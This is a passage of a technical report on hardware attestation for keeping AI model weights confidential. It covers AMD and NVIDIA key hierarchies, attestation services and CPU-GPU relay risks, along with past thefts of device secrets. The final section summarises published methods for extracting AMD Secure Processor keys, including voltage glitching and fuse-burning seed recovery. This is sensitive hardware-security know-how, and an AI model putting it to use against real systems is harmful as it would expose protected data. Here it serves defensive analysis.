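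The customer does not trust the operator, who controls the hypervisor, but the operator can do little to abuse this setting because the firmware never accepts a reported TCB above the installed one. A dishonest operator can make a machine's TCB look older than it is, which may cause verifiers to reject the machine, but cannot make it look newer.

For the verifier, the reported TCB is the most important of the four, because the signature confirms it. A report that claims reported TCB 20 verifies only against the certificate for version 20, and software with the seeds for version 19 cannot produce that signature. The chip's firmware just writes the other three into the report, so someone who had stolen the key for version 19 could put any numbers there. With the numbers from the last row of the table, the forgery would look just like a report from the honest machine in that row. A company that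 wants to exclude version 19 therefore has to require a reported TCB of at least 20 and wait for slow operators to switch.

The committed and launch values are useful even when the reported TCB is high enough. If the committed TCB is lower than the company's minimum, the operator could roll back to older SNP firmware without restarting the machine. A low launch TCB means the virtual machine started under firmware that may have had a flaw, and the company may prefer to restart the virtual machine before releasing the weights.

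### A shared key for cloud providers

The VCEK's certificate identifies the chip, so a customer who collects these certificates can tell whether two virtual machines are on the same server and can begin to count a provider's machines. Some providers object to this, so in late 2022 AMD added an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), to its firmware specification.

AMD holds the seed for the VLEK. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes it as a 256-bit value, different for each combination of cloud provider and product line. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for publishing reference values, describes the VLEK as coming from a secret that AMD and the provider share. The loading procedure in AMD's firmware specification does not give the provider a readable copy, however:

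1. The provider asks the KDS for a VLEK, and supplies a chip identifier and a TCB version.
2. The KDS starts from the provider's seed and computes a "hashstick" for that version, AMD's name for a seed that firmware can hash further to get older versions.
3. It encrypts the hashstick with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip, and sends the result to the provider.
4. The provider's hypervisor loads the encrypted hashstick into the Secure Processor, which decrypts it and keeps it in internal memory.

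The hashstick's version must equal the reported TCB. If the reported TCB changes, the Secure Processor deletes the hashstick and the provider has to load a new one. The provider handles only ciphertext that no other chip can decrypt. But anyone who extracted the chip secret from which the encryption key is derived could also decrypt the hashstick.

A different intermediate key, the AMD SEV-VLEK Key, signs the VLEK's certificate, under the same ARK. The certificate contains the provider's identifier instead of the chip identifier found in a VCEK certificate. AMD takes the provider's identifier from the certificate that the provider uses to log in to the KDS. The attestation report has its own field for the chip identifier, which the provider must also blank to hide the chip. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that virtual machines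 can normally choose which key signs their reports. However, a provider can disable the VCEK when it launches a virtual machine, leaving only the VLEK.

A VLEK signature ties a report to a provider, a product line and a TCB version. This gives the company guarding its weights an advantage over the VCEK, because an attacker who buys a Milan processor and extracts its VCEK seeds still has no key certified for the company's cloud provider. If the key server accepts only reports signed with that provider's VLEK, the attacker needs a chip that the provider has enrolled. The company then depends on the provider to protect the provider's KDS login, since anyone able to use it could request a hashstick for their own chip.

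Asad and colleagues consider the two keys equivalent for a verifier, apart from whether it can identify the chip. This is true as long as nobody steals them. All of a provider's machines in one product line at one TCB version sign with the same VLEK, so a thief who extracted it from one server could forge reports from any of them. The certificate would not help identify the compromised server. The VLEK also conflicts with Sakurai's proposal that the owner sign a certificate for each chip it trusts, because the VLEK's certificate has no chip identifier to match against the owner's certificate.

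## NVIDIA: GPU identity keys and the attestation service

In the running example the weights end up in a GPU, so the company's key server has to check that chip as well as the processor. NVIDIA first built confidential computing into the H100, a data-centre GPU from its Hopper generation. The GPU still depends on a protected virtual machine on the processor to run NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU.

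NVIDIA's public documents describe the GPU's security engines only in outline, and most of the firmware is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the design by intercepting the traffic between an H100 and its partly open-source driver and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents and white papers.

### From the fuses to the attestation key

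NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the fuses of every H100, keeps the matching public key and destroys all copies of the private one, according to its white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). Intel and AMD have to keep something from which they can compute a chip's public keys, because they issue a new certificate for each patch level. NVIDIA certifies only one identity key per chip, so it doesn't need any secret from the chip afterwards. Outsiders have to trust NVIDIA's statement that it destroyed the copies.

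At each full reset, the GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, by mixing a fused secret with measurements of some of its firmware. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key rather than signing attestation reports itself. An earlier version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) described the inputs as measurements of security fuses, so the exact inputs are uncertain. If they do include firmware measurements, changing the measured firmware changes the key, a property that *One Glitch to Rule Them All* recommended for AMD's chips.

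A stolen attestation key is useful only for the firmware it belongs to, because the attestation certificate contains a firmware identifier and verifiers check that it matches the report. A thief with the identity key could certify their own attestation keys. Updating the firmware would not stop this, because the identity key never changes, so NVIDIA would have to revoke the chip's certificate. AMD's first two server generations had a similar weakness in their fixed Chip Endorsement Key.

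Outsiders do not know for certain which part of the GPU handles these keys. According to NVIDIA's patents, it is an engine called SEC2, which alone can read the identity key. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, it is a different engine, the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues think the difference does not matter for security, since both engines are inside the trusted part of the chip. It would still matter to anyone judging how hard the key is to extract.

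NVIDIA writes and signs all the firmware on the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the signature on the next program before running it. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip checks the Foundation Security Processor's own firmware. The code-signing certificates stolen from NVIDIA in 2022 were for Windows software, not GPU firmware.

### The certificate chain

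A verifier checks five certificates for a GPU. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the provisioner that signed the identity certificate, the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own.

This chain is easy to confuse with a similar one for NVIDIA's switch trays, the units that connect the GPUs in a rack. Each tray contains a TPM, and NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes how the company certifies the TPM's key.

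| Level | GPU | TPM in a switch tray |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root certificate | NVIDIA Identity Root CA |
| First intermediate | GPU model | TPM identity, kept at NVIDIA's headquarters |
| Second intermediate | Provisioner | Provisioning facility, with multiple instances for each manufacturing facility |
| Device | Identity key in the fuses | Attestation key in the TPM, which signs the reports |
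| Report signing | Attestation key, derived at each reset | No separate key |

NVIDIA documents the factory intermediates only for the TPMs. The name "provisioner" suggests a similar arrangement for GPUs, but Gu and colleagues do not say where NVIDIA keeps that key or how many provisioners there are. These details would affect the risk considerably, because a signing key in a factory is exposed to more people than one at headquarters, and anyone who copied a GPU provisioner's key could certify GPUs that do not exist.

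Certificate expiry may not stop the use of a stolen GPU key. Intel publishes a sample attestation token for two GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, and the GPU certificates in it expire on 31 December 9999. The certificates on the reference values in the same sample expire in 2027. If real GPU certificates match the sample, a stolen GPU key stays valid until NVIDIA revokes it.

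### Checking one GPU

When the virtual machine loads the driver, the driver opens a session with the GPU using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device and exchanging keys with it. The driver and GPU use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret and use them to encrypt or authenticate traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The host can see this connection and the shared memory where the driver leaves data for the GPU.

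The virtual machine then has to establish that the device at the other end is a genuine GPU running approved firmware. Nertney lists 30 steps for doing this through NVIDIA's online service as it stood in 2023, which reduce to seven:

1. The client software generates a random number of at least 128 bits and passes it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts the number in a report with 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It adds the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card, and signs the report with the attestation key.
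3. The client sends the report, the GPU's certificates and the random number to NVIDIA's service.
4. The service checks the certificates up to NVIDIA's root and rejects the report if NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
5. It verifies the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate.
6. It fetches NVIDIA's signed reference values for that driver and VBIOS, checks their signatures and certificates, and compares them with the measurements.
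7. It signs a token containing the result and returns it to the client, which passes it to the relying party.

If NVIDIA has no reference values for a driver version, the check fails. NVIDIA could therefore stop a driver from passing attestation by withdrawing one file, without revoking any GPU.

NVIDIA's attestation service stores each random number for 24 hours and rejects requests that reuse it for the same GPU. But each of its servers keeps a separate list, so a repeated request might succeed on another one. The key server should generate the random number itself and check that the token contains it.

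The key that signs the token has a certificate that lasts 24 hours. The relying party verifies the signature with public keys that NVIDIA's service also publishes, then applies its own policy. The verdict also depends on the service's policy, which can accept a GPU despite a known mismatch. A careful key server therefore also reads the individual fields. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists them, including whether the measurements matched, whether debugging is on, and the status of each set of certificates. There is also a warning for a certificate that NVIDIA has put on hold, a suspension it can later lift.

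### Three services, and life without them

The procedure uses three separate NVIDIA services, which NVIDIA markets together as its Attestation Suite. The Remote Attestation Service returns the verdict. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service distributes the signed reference values, in one file for the driver and another for the VBIOS. The OCSP service handles revocation queries.

A customer can avoid the Remote Attestation Service by running NVIDIA's verification software inside the virtual machine. The software makes the same checks, using its own copies of the GPU root and the separate root for reference values. The customer then doesn't have to trust NVIDIA's token-signing key but, as with Intel Trust Authority's local option, still depends on the RIM and OCSP services.

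The RIM server, like a local cache of Intel's files, only distributes files the vendor has already signed. The OCSP server is more sensitive because it continually signs new responses. Someone who stole its signing key could make a certificate that NVIDIA had revoked appear valid.

NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the OCSP service includes a sample response from September 2024 that is valid for one day. A verifier can include a random number in its query to prevent replay of an old response. The sample query omits this number, so anyone could replay the response until it expired. Under the terms on the same page, the attestation services and software can be used without an enterprise licence only for development, and a company needs the licence before it sells a service that includes them.

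This design is hard to use without an internet connection. On an isolated machine with TDX and an H200, another Hopper GPU, the local verifier failed when its OCSP request timed out. To verify GPUs offline, users have to collect and update the reference values, certificates and revocation data by hand, and one has asked NVIDIA to document how often to refresh them. Nertney had promised options for isolated networks but warned that local revocation data could be out of date.

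Each answer is valid for one day, so a site that imports data once a week must either reject its GPUs for most of the week or accept expired answers. If the verifier requires its own random number in the answer, no stored copy will pass.

### What ties the GPU to the processor

The company's key server now has two valid reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU, but they do not show that the two chips are in the same machine. Intel Trust Authority's combined check, for instance, takes separate evidence from each chip. A matching random number would show that both reports are recent, but the fields that Gu and colleagues found in the GPU's report do not identify a processor or a virtual machine. A dishonest operator could pair the processor's report from one server with the report of a genuine GPU somewhere else, which engineers call a relay attack.

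The software in the virtual machine has to link the attestation report to the GPU. The driver fetches the report while setting up the encrypted session, so honest software can tie the report to the GPU it is communicating with and refuse to send data until the report passes. According to NVIDIA, the driver uses a "ready-state" to track whether the machine has met the attestation requirements, and it will not load if someone later sets that state back to zero. The operator cannot swap the GPU unnoticed later, because another GPU would not have the session's keys. Starting a new session requires a reset that wipes the GPU's memory.

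The company can rely on all this remotely only if it knows which software is running, which it learns from the processor's report. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of a reference design for running proprietary models, keeps the GPU driver inside the virtual machine and off the host. The model's owner must register the digest of the whole disk image before releasing production keys. If the virtual machine downloads the driver after it starts, the company needs another way to check the driver.

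The combined check therefore fails if the processor's half fails. Gu and colleagues note that compromising the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too, and other researchers have used a stolen Intel key to defeat GPU attestation. The attacker in that case does not need to touch the GPU, which can send a genuine report to malicious software. A stolen GPU identity key would let a fake GPU pass attestation and receive the weights from a genuine virtual machine. The company has to trust both chipmakers, since a failure by either is enough to expose the weights.

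Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA engineers have drafted a common format for combined attestation results in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Under the draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a relying party should release secrets only when the verifier has established that all the parts are trustworthy and belong together. However, the field that would record this is optional and can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and its definition does not specify how the verifier must prove it. Operators of key servers should require "true" and find out how the verifier reached it.

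The draft also describes the machine only at the moment of the check. It assumes that nobody adds a GPU later and requires the platform to block any attempt to add one. Another field records the purpose of the GPU check, so that nobody can present a result from routine hardware monitoring as evidence for confidential computing.

The draft's sample token has an overall status of "affirming", yet it lists the TDX platform as "OutOfDate" and shows no reference values for the GPU's fuses or for some of its microcode, so the details are worth reading along with the overall status. The sample is illustrative and may not reflect what a real verifier would accept. IETF's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a July revision, still aims to bind the parts cryptographically.

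NVIDIA also considers the matter unsettled. Two of its engineers (Nertney and Gilson, June 2026) wrote that one difficulty they met in extending attestation to new hardware was binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

### Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* uses the same software, steps and token format for a single Blackwell GPU as for Hopper. Some of NVIDIA's documentation is out of date and still defines the architecture check as passing only for Hopper and the older Ampere generation, although two Blackwell GPUs pass it in Intel's sample token.

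Blackwell's larger change is that it encrypts NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode in which one virtual machine controls eight GPUs. On Hopper, data passes between those GPUs unencrypted, so it is readable at the link's switches. Version 3 of NVIDIA's token has an optional field listing the GPU's connections to the switches, which could help a verifier check that a group of GPUs belongs together. The draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data with one another, so it does not cover this case, which arises when a model is too large for one GPU.

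Blackwell also supports TDISP, a standard for admitting a device directly into a virtual machine's protected environment. Once the virtual machine trusts the GPU, the two can exchange data over an encrypted hardware link without the driver first copying it through shared memory. This requires a compatible processor and, if the connection includes a switch, a compatible switch. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described TDISP as a future alternative. TDISP strengthens the local connection, but the remote key server still needs evidence that the virtual machine is connected to the right GPU.

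The Rubin generation extends the protected environment to a whole rack. TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single system of NVIDIA's Vera processors, Rubin GPUs and NVLink connections, with encrypted high-speed links. A verifier has to check dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one machine.

NVIDIA has published a separate root certificate for the platform identity of Vera Rubin switch trays, with one intermediate for the product and four below it. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes another chain, in which a root certifies an intermediate for each product and the intermediate certifies the key that signs the reference values. A verifier that checks a whole rack may therefore need several NVIDIA roots as trust anchors. The reference values use CoRIM, the format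 in which the IETF draft would publish AMD's. Under the combined-result draft, GPUs would also have CoRIM files.

NVIDIA also makes the processors in these racks, so attestation no longer involves Intel or AMD. Fewer companies can expose the weights by losing control of a key, but attestation of both the processors and the GPUs depends on NVIDIA's keys.

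## Whether chipmakers keep the secrets they put in each chip

NVIDIA says that it destroys its copies of a GPU's private identity key, and Intel says that it keeps one of the two secrets in each processor. AMD's certificate specifications do not cover this, but its certificate service could hardly work unless the company kept something. A vendor that keeps such a secret can sign attestation reports as that chip, and so can anyone who copies the secret from the vendor.

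| Secret | Does the vendor keep it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's root provisioning key | Yes | Company statement |
| Intel's root sealing key | No | Company statement |
| Intel's shared keys for multi-socket servers | The server's owner chooses | Company statement, with a flag in each certificate |
| The secret behind an AMD chip's VCEK | Yes, in some form | Inference from how the service works |
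| AMD's VLEK seeds for cloud providers | Yes | Company statement |
| NVIDIA's GPU identity key | No | Company statement |
| The fused secret behind NVIDIA's attestation key | Unknown | None |

### Intel's two root keys

Intel keeps each chip's root provisioning key so that it can compute and certify the chip's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Jackson's master's thesis on SGX describes the process. A hardware security module generates the root keys at random in a guarded, offline site called the Intel Key Generation Facility. Intel records every key in a database and sends the keys to its factories, which burn them into each chip's fuses. The facility passes only one-way derivatives to Intel's online servers, so an intruder on those servers could misuse the derivatives but could not recover the root keys from them.

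Jackson wrote while Intel still used EPID, an attestation scheme it has since retired. According to heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, older Intel documents describe a copy of the root provisioning key in a hardware security module in a protected data centre, but Intel no longer provides documentation on the key. Intel's engineers confirmed in 2025 that the copy exists.

According to an Intel support article, the company generates the root sealing key at random, burns it into the fuses and then removes all traces of it from its systems. The article, a response to a customer who could not validate how the key stays private from Intel, offers no way to do so. A forum user called essencejay asked much the same question and received the same assurance from Intel's customer support. If this assurance is true, a thief with Intel's whole database of provisioning keys could forge quotes but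 could not decrypt the files that enclaves have stored on disk.

### Registering a multi-socket server

A server with two or more processors has to attest as one machine, although each processor has different secrets in its fuses. The processors therefore agree on a shared set of platform keys. Intel's guide to attestation on these servers describes the steps:

1. When the server first starts, the processors' microcode generates random platform keys.
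2. Each processor encrypts the platform keys under its own hardware key, and the server's startup firmware stores the results for later starts.
3. The microcode produces a platform manifest, a file that describes all the processors and contains platform keys encrypted with a 3072-bit RSA public key belonging to Intel. Each processor signs the manifest.
4. The owner sends the manifest to Intel's Registration Service, which checks the signatures against its database of processor certificates. It rejects the server if Intel has revoked any of the processors or if they do not belong together.
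5. The service decrypts the platform keys and derives the public half of the PCK from them, so that Intel can certify it.

An unregistered server can still run enclaves, but it cannot attest to anyone outside.

Intel's interface documentation describes two ways for the owner to send the manifest, called direct and indirect registration. In direct registration, the owner sends it to the Registration Service, which stores the platform keys. The owner can later request certificates with just the server's identifier. In indirect registration, the owner includes the manifest in a request for a certificate. Intel discards the platform keys as soon as it has derived the PCK, and keeps only general data about the server. The CachedKeys field in every PCK certificate is "true" if Intel stored the keys and "false" otherwise.

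The owner can change this choice only through a factory reset of SGX, which creates new platform keys and a new manifest. Without a reset, Intel refuses direct registration of a server that began with indirect registration, and a server that began with direct registration keeps the value "true". With indirect registration, the owner must also keep the manifest, because every later certificate request must include it. Intel's TDX setup guide warns that its retrieval tool can collect a given manifest only once, so an owner who loses the file has to reset the server.

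The company in the running example could have its key server accept only certificates with CachedKeys set to "false". This would protect the model weights if someone later stole Intel's database of platform keys, provided that Intel deletes the keys as it says. It would not protect them from an intruder who was already inside the Registration Service when the manifest arrived. The owner's saved manifest is also a risk, because anyone who obtained it and stole Intel's private RSA key could decrypt the platform keys in it.

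Security updates limit the damage from a theft of stored platform keys. When an update raises the microcode's security version number (SVN), the server generates a new platform key, and Intel cannot certify the new patch level until the owner sends an updated manifest. If the new key is independent of the old ones, a thief who copied the stored keys before the update cannot use them to sign at the new level. Intel says such updates generally happen no more than twice a year.

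Anandakumar, another user of Intel's forum, asked why Intel needs the platform keys instead of just a hash of them, and worried that the same keys protect stored data. An Intel employee replied that the server sends only its provisioning root keys and that separate sealing root keys never leave the machine. The employee did not answer the question about the hash, but the interface documentation suggests that Intel needs the keys because it derives a different PCK for each patch level and cannot compute any of them from a hash.

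### What AMD must hold

As AMD's specification describes it, the Key Distribution Service (KDS) certifies a chip's VCEK without contacting the chip or storing finished certificates. It must therefore get the public key for each request in one of two ways:

- It can calculate the key, for which it needs a secret. The hash chain operates on secret values and produces a key pair only at the end, so nobody can get from one version's public key to another's.
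- It can look the key up in a table, which needs an entry for every combination of versions that the KDS accepts.

For a Milan chip, AMD gives the valid range as 0 to 127 for three of the version numbers and 0 to 255 for the fourth. A complete table for one chip would therefore contain

128 × 128 × 128 × 256 = 2²⁹ ≈ 537 million public keys

At 48 bytes each, the total is about 26 gigabytes per processor. Turin chips have a fifth version number, which raises the total to about 3.3 terabytes. A single 48-byte seed would do the same job, so AMD almost certainly keeps a secret for each chip.

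AMD's specification is unclear on whether the KDS accepts version numbers above the latest release, which leaves a gap in the argument. If the KDS rejects them, the table needs to cover only released firmware and could be small. But AMD releases new firmware for chips it sold years earlier, and each release requires new public keys. Unless AMD calculated all of these keys before the chip left the factory, it still has to keep the chip's secret somewhere, perhaps offline.

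AMD does not need to keep the secret in the fuses. A request cannot specify a bootloader version above 127, so AMD could instead keep the root seed hashed 128 times, which is the seed for version 127. Nobody could recover the root seed from this value, but it yields the VCEK for every combination of versions that the KDS accepts, so it would be almost as useful to a thief as the root seed.

It would be safer to keep only the seeds for current firmware online and replace them after each release, so that a thief with old seeds could not sign for a newer bootloader. However, if the KDS issues certificates for unreleased firmware, it needs either seeds for future versions or a large table of public keys.

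AMD documents that it holds seeds for the VLEK, the key that a cloud provider's machines share. The VLEK loading procedure is further evidence that AMD keeps copies of secrets held in individual chips, because its Key Distribution Service (KDS) must have a chip's secret, or a key derived from it, to encrypt a hashstick for that chip. This secret may differ from the one used to derive the VCEK.

Sakurai writes that for TEEs in general, the vendor knows either the chip's attestation key or the secret used to produce it. This fits Intel and AMD, but the H100's identity key would be an exception if NVIDIA's account is correct.

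AMD does not say who generates the chips' seeds, or whether the KDS stores them inside its hardware security modules or in an encrypted database next to the modules. At 48 bytes each, the seeds for ten million processors would take up only 480 megabytes.

### NVIDIA and keys made on the chip

NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 does not say where the company generates a GPU's identity key pair. NVIDIA probably does this outside the GPU, because a GPU that generated its own key would leave no copies to destroy. Outsiders do not know how long the copies exist or which sites handle them. They also do not know whether NVIDIA keeps the separate fused secret from which the GPU derives its attestation key, though the company has no need to.

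A chip can instead generate its own secret. During factory testing, its random number generator produces the secret, and the chip writes it to its own fuses and computes a key pair. The chip outputs only the public key, which the factory sends to the vendor for certification. The vendor then holds a list of public keys, which a thief could not use to sign anything.

The vendor would lose several conveniences:

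- **Certificates for new firmware.** A key that changes with the firmware version, such as the VCEK or the PCK, gives the chip a new public key after every security update. The vendor could not compute that key, so each machine would have to send it with proof of where it came from. Multi-socket Intel servers already do something similar when they send a new manifest. A fixed identity key, as on NVIDIA's GPUs, avoids the exchange, but firmware updates then cannot shut out a thief.
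- **Advance preparation.** Cloud providers could no longer download certificates before installing an update.
- **Recovery from mistakes.** A vendor that keeps the seeds can recompute a lost public key, or calculate keys for a new signature algorithm, without contacting the machines.
- **Control over randomness.** A vendor can inspect and replace a central key generator. A flawed generator in a chip's design would produce weak keys in every unit sold.

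If each chip generated its own key, a thief would have no store of private keys or seeds to steal. Customers would still have to trust the vendor, because they could not easily confirm that the chip had generated its key, and the vendor could still certify a key that was not in any chip.

### Two thefts of device secrets

Thieves have stolen device secrets from manufacturers in other industries. The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code about once a minute. Each token computes its codes from the time and a secret seed. RSA gave each customer the seeds for the tokens it had bought, so that the customer's login server could compute the same codes, and RSA also kept copies.

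In March 2011 intruders entered RSA's network after an employee opened a spreadsheet attached to a phishing email. RSA announced on 17 March that the intruders had taken information related to SecurID, but did not say what it was. Ten years later, former employees told *Wired* that the intruders had copied the seeds.

About 40 million tokens were in use. To log in, an attacker with a seed also needed the user's PIN and had to know whose token it was. In May 2011 the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its network, and the next month RSA confirmed that the attackers had used information from the March theft. Lockheed Martin said the attackers had not obtained any customer, programme or employee data. RSA offered many customers new tokens, and EMC recorded a charge of $66 million for the response.

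A key server that accepts any genuine chip has no second check comparable to the PIN. Replacing the secrets would also be harder than it was for RSA, which could send customers new tokens, because a processor's fuses are permanent.

The other theft involved SIM cards. Each card contains a secret key, which the card and the mobile network use to derive the keys that encrypt calls. Gemalto, a Dutch company that made about two billion SIM cards a year, wrote the secret keys into its cards and sent copies to the mobile operators. In February 2015 *The Intercept* published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In them, the British intelligence agency GCHQ described a joint operation with the NSA to collect SIM keys in bulk, partly by searching emails and file transfers between card makers and operators. According to the documents, the operation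 collected 300,000 keys for Somalia alone.

With a SIM card's key, an agency can decrypt 2G calls recorded from the air without the operator's help or a trace in its network. Six days after the report, Gemalto said that the agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011 but had reached only its office networks, and that this could not have led to key theft on a massive scale. It had by then introduced a secure transfer system with most operators, and said that keys could have been stolen only in rare cases where the system wasn't used. It added that stolen keys would expose only 2G communications, and that it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators named in the documents, including the Somali one.

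Six days was a short time to investigate intrusions that intelligence agencies had carried out several years earlier, so the scale of the theft remains uncertain. According to both Gemalto and the agencies' documents, keys were vulnerable during transfer from manufacturer to operator. By Jackson's account, Intel's root provisioning keys also have to be moved, from the offline facility that generates them to the factories that burn them into chips.

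## Device keys extracted from AMD processors, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who cannot get a chip's secret from the vendor can try to extract it from the chip itself. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers published three extractions of such secrets from AMD's server processors. Each time, they ran their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, which signs the attestation reports.

### 2019: old firmware and a key that never changed

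The first EPYC generation, code-named Naples, has the original form of SEV and a fixed Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, found flaws in the Secure Processor's firmware and used them to extract this key from three chips. AMD issued fixed firmware, but a Naples processor accepts any release that AMD has signed, so the operator of a fully patched server could still reinstall a flawed one.

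At that time, before an SEV virtual machine started, the customer and the Secure Processor agreed on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. A chain of signatures from AMD's root through the CEK showed the customer that it was communicating with a genuine chip, and the customer then sent the disk encryption key over the protected channel. Someone with a stolen CEK could impersonate the chip in this exchange. In the running example, the company would send the attacker the key to its model weights.

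A stolen CEK could also be used against virtual machines that were already running. When a cloud provider moves a virtual machine between servers under SEV, the Secure Processor on the old server checks the new server's certificates and then encrypts the virtual machine's memory for it. A malicious operator could use a stolen CEK to pass off a program as the new server and have an uncompromised chip send it the virtual machine. The customer could prevent this by forbidding migration when launching the virtual machine.

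An attacker could use a key stolen from any Naples chip, because these checks accepted every CEK that AMD had certified. A customer's virtual machine was therefore at risk even on a server with no flaws. SEV also let cloud providers certify their machines with their own key, but this does not help a customer who distrusts the provider.

Buhren and colleagues concluded that software updates alone could not solve the problem. They reported the extracted keys to AMD so that it could revoke the certificates, although *One Glitch to Rule Them All* later described the CEK as irrevocable. AMD's remedy was a versioned key (VCEK), introduced with the third-generation Milan processors, which lets a verifier reject reports signed under a flawed firmware release.

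### 2021: a voltage drop during startup

The 2019 extraction depended on a firmware bug, which AMD could fix in later releases. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes an attack that works without such a bug. A regulator on the motherboard supplies the processor's power and receives commands from it over a small set of wires. By connecting to those wires, the researchers could briefly lower the Secure Processor's voltage, causing it to compute wrongly.

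The researchers used a voltage drop to cause an error in the boot ROM, which loads a public key from the motherboard's flash memory, compares the key's hash with values stored in the chip, and uses the key to verify the firmware. The error made the boot ROM accept the researchers' own public key, and from then on the chip ran any firmware they signed.

The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors, the only core designs that supported SEV at the time. It used a microcontroller that cost about $30 and a flash programmer that cost about $12. Once the researchers had found how deep and how long the voltage drop should be for a given processor, the attack ran automatically.

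Milan's versioned keys did not prevent this attack. The researchers signed their own firmware file, so they could give it the highest version number, 255. The chip applies no hashes at that version, so the value it gives the firmware is as useful as the root seed. From that value, the researchers could compute the chip's VCEK for every combination of firmware versions. As proof, they published signatures over their paper's title that anyone can check against public keys from AMD's servers.

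AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. According to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, AMD said the attack had little practical importance because it requires physical access to a server. Buhren replied that the attacker needs access to an EPYC processor, but not necessarily the one running the victim's virtual machine.

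Buhren's reply is the stronger argument for any verifier that accepts every genuine chip, because an attacker can work on a second-hand Milan processor without touching the guarded server. AMD's argument would hold for a verifier that accepts only listed chips, all kept in guarded buildings. AMD could not change the boot ROM in processors it had already sold, and requiring newer firmware does not stop an attacker who can sign for every firmware version.

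### 2026: software alone, on Milan

In May 2026 Shen and Qin published *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, which describes a key extraction from Milan that needs no wires or special equipment. The attack combines a flaw in how Milan decrypts firmware with one in how it protects its fuses. The attacker needs administrator control of the server and must be able to rewrite the flash memory that stores its firmware. The server's remote management controller allows such rewriting. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand such an attacker, since SEV-SNP treats both the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware as untrusted.

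AMD signs the Secure Processor's firmware and also encrypts some releases. On earlier chips the signature covers the decrypted firmware, but on Milan it covers the encrypted file. Milan's boot ROM verifies the signature, decrypts the file and runs the result without checking it again, so the code that runs depends on the decryption key as well as the signed file.

The chip reads that decryption key, in encrypted form, from the same flash memory. An authentication code is supposed to stop anyone from replacing the key, but the secret used to compute the code is identical in every Milan processor. Anyone who extracts the secret once can make any Milan chip accept a different decryption key.

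A wrong key normally turns the firmware into garbage, but an attacker can try many keys and keep one that produces a useful beginning. Fixing the first *n* bits of the result takes about 2ⁿ attempts. One four-byte instruction takes about 2³² attempts, which the researchers' search completed in minutes. Two instructions would take about 2⁶⁴, which is infeasible. One is enough if it makes the processor jump to code that the attacker has already placed in the chip's memory. The researchers used this to run a bootloader that does everything AMD's does, so the server and its operating system start and run normally.

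AMD had listed the decryption flaw in a bulletin in 2021 without technical details, and nobody had publicly shown that it was exploitable. AMD's fix, starting with version 1.0.0.3 of the Milan firmware package, was to stop shipping encrypted firmware and raise the bootloader's security version number (SVN). Neither change removed the flaw from the boot ROM, and Milan lets an operator reinstall an old bootloader at any time, so the attack still works on Milan processors.

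The new SVN still limited the damage. The attacker's code takes over from a bootloader with the lowest SVN, so the chip gives it only the seed for that version, and seeds for newer versions cannot be derived from it. A key server that requires a newer bootloader therefore rejects everything the attacker can sign. Shen and Qin found the fix cryptographically effective against the decryption flaw alone.

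The boot ROM blocks reads of the secret fuses, and the researchers' attempts to read the seed returned only zeros. But the chip writes fuses through a separate circuit that the block does not cover. The bootloader can use this circuit because motherboard makers use it to lock a processor to their own firmware, and nothing restricts it to the fuses they need. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use this write access to read the secret fuses.

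One way is to replace the key that the chip trusts. The boot ROM normally checks the firmware-signing key against a hash of AMD's key built into the ROM. The researchers found an undocumented group of fuses for the hash of another key. If those fuses are not blank, the boot ROM uses that hash instead. An attacker who writes the hash of their own key there can sign firmware with version number 255 and collect the equivalent of the root seed, as in 2021 but without the voltage fault.

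The other method recovers the seed by burning its fuses one at a time. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so burning one changes the seed, and the signing key derived from it, only if that bit was 0. The attacker burns a bit, restarts the machine and checks whether the key has changed. Repeating this for all 256 bits gives the whole seed. AMD had designed error correction and a checksum for these fuses, which would have stopped the chip from starting after enough tampering, but it left both switched off.

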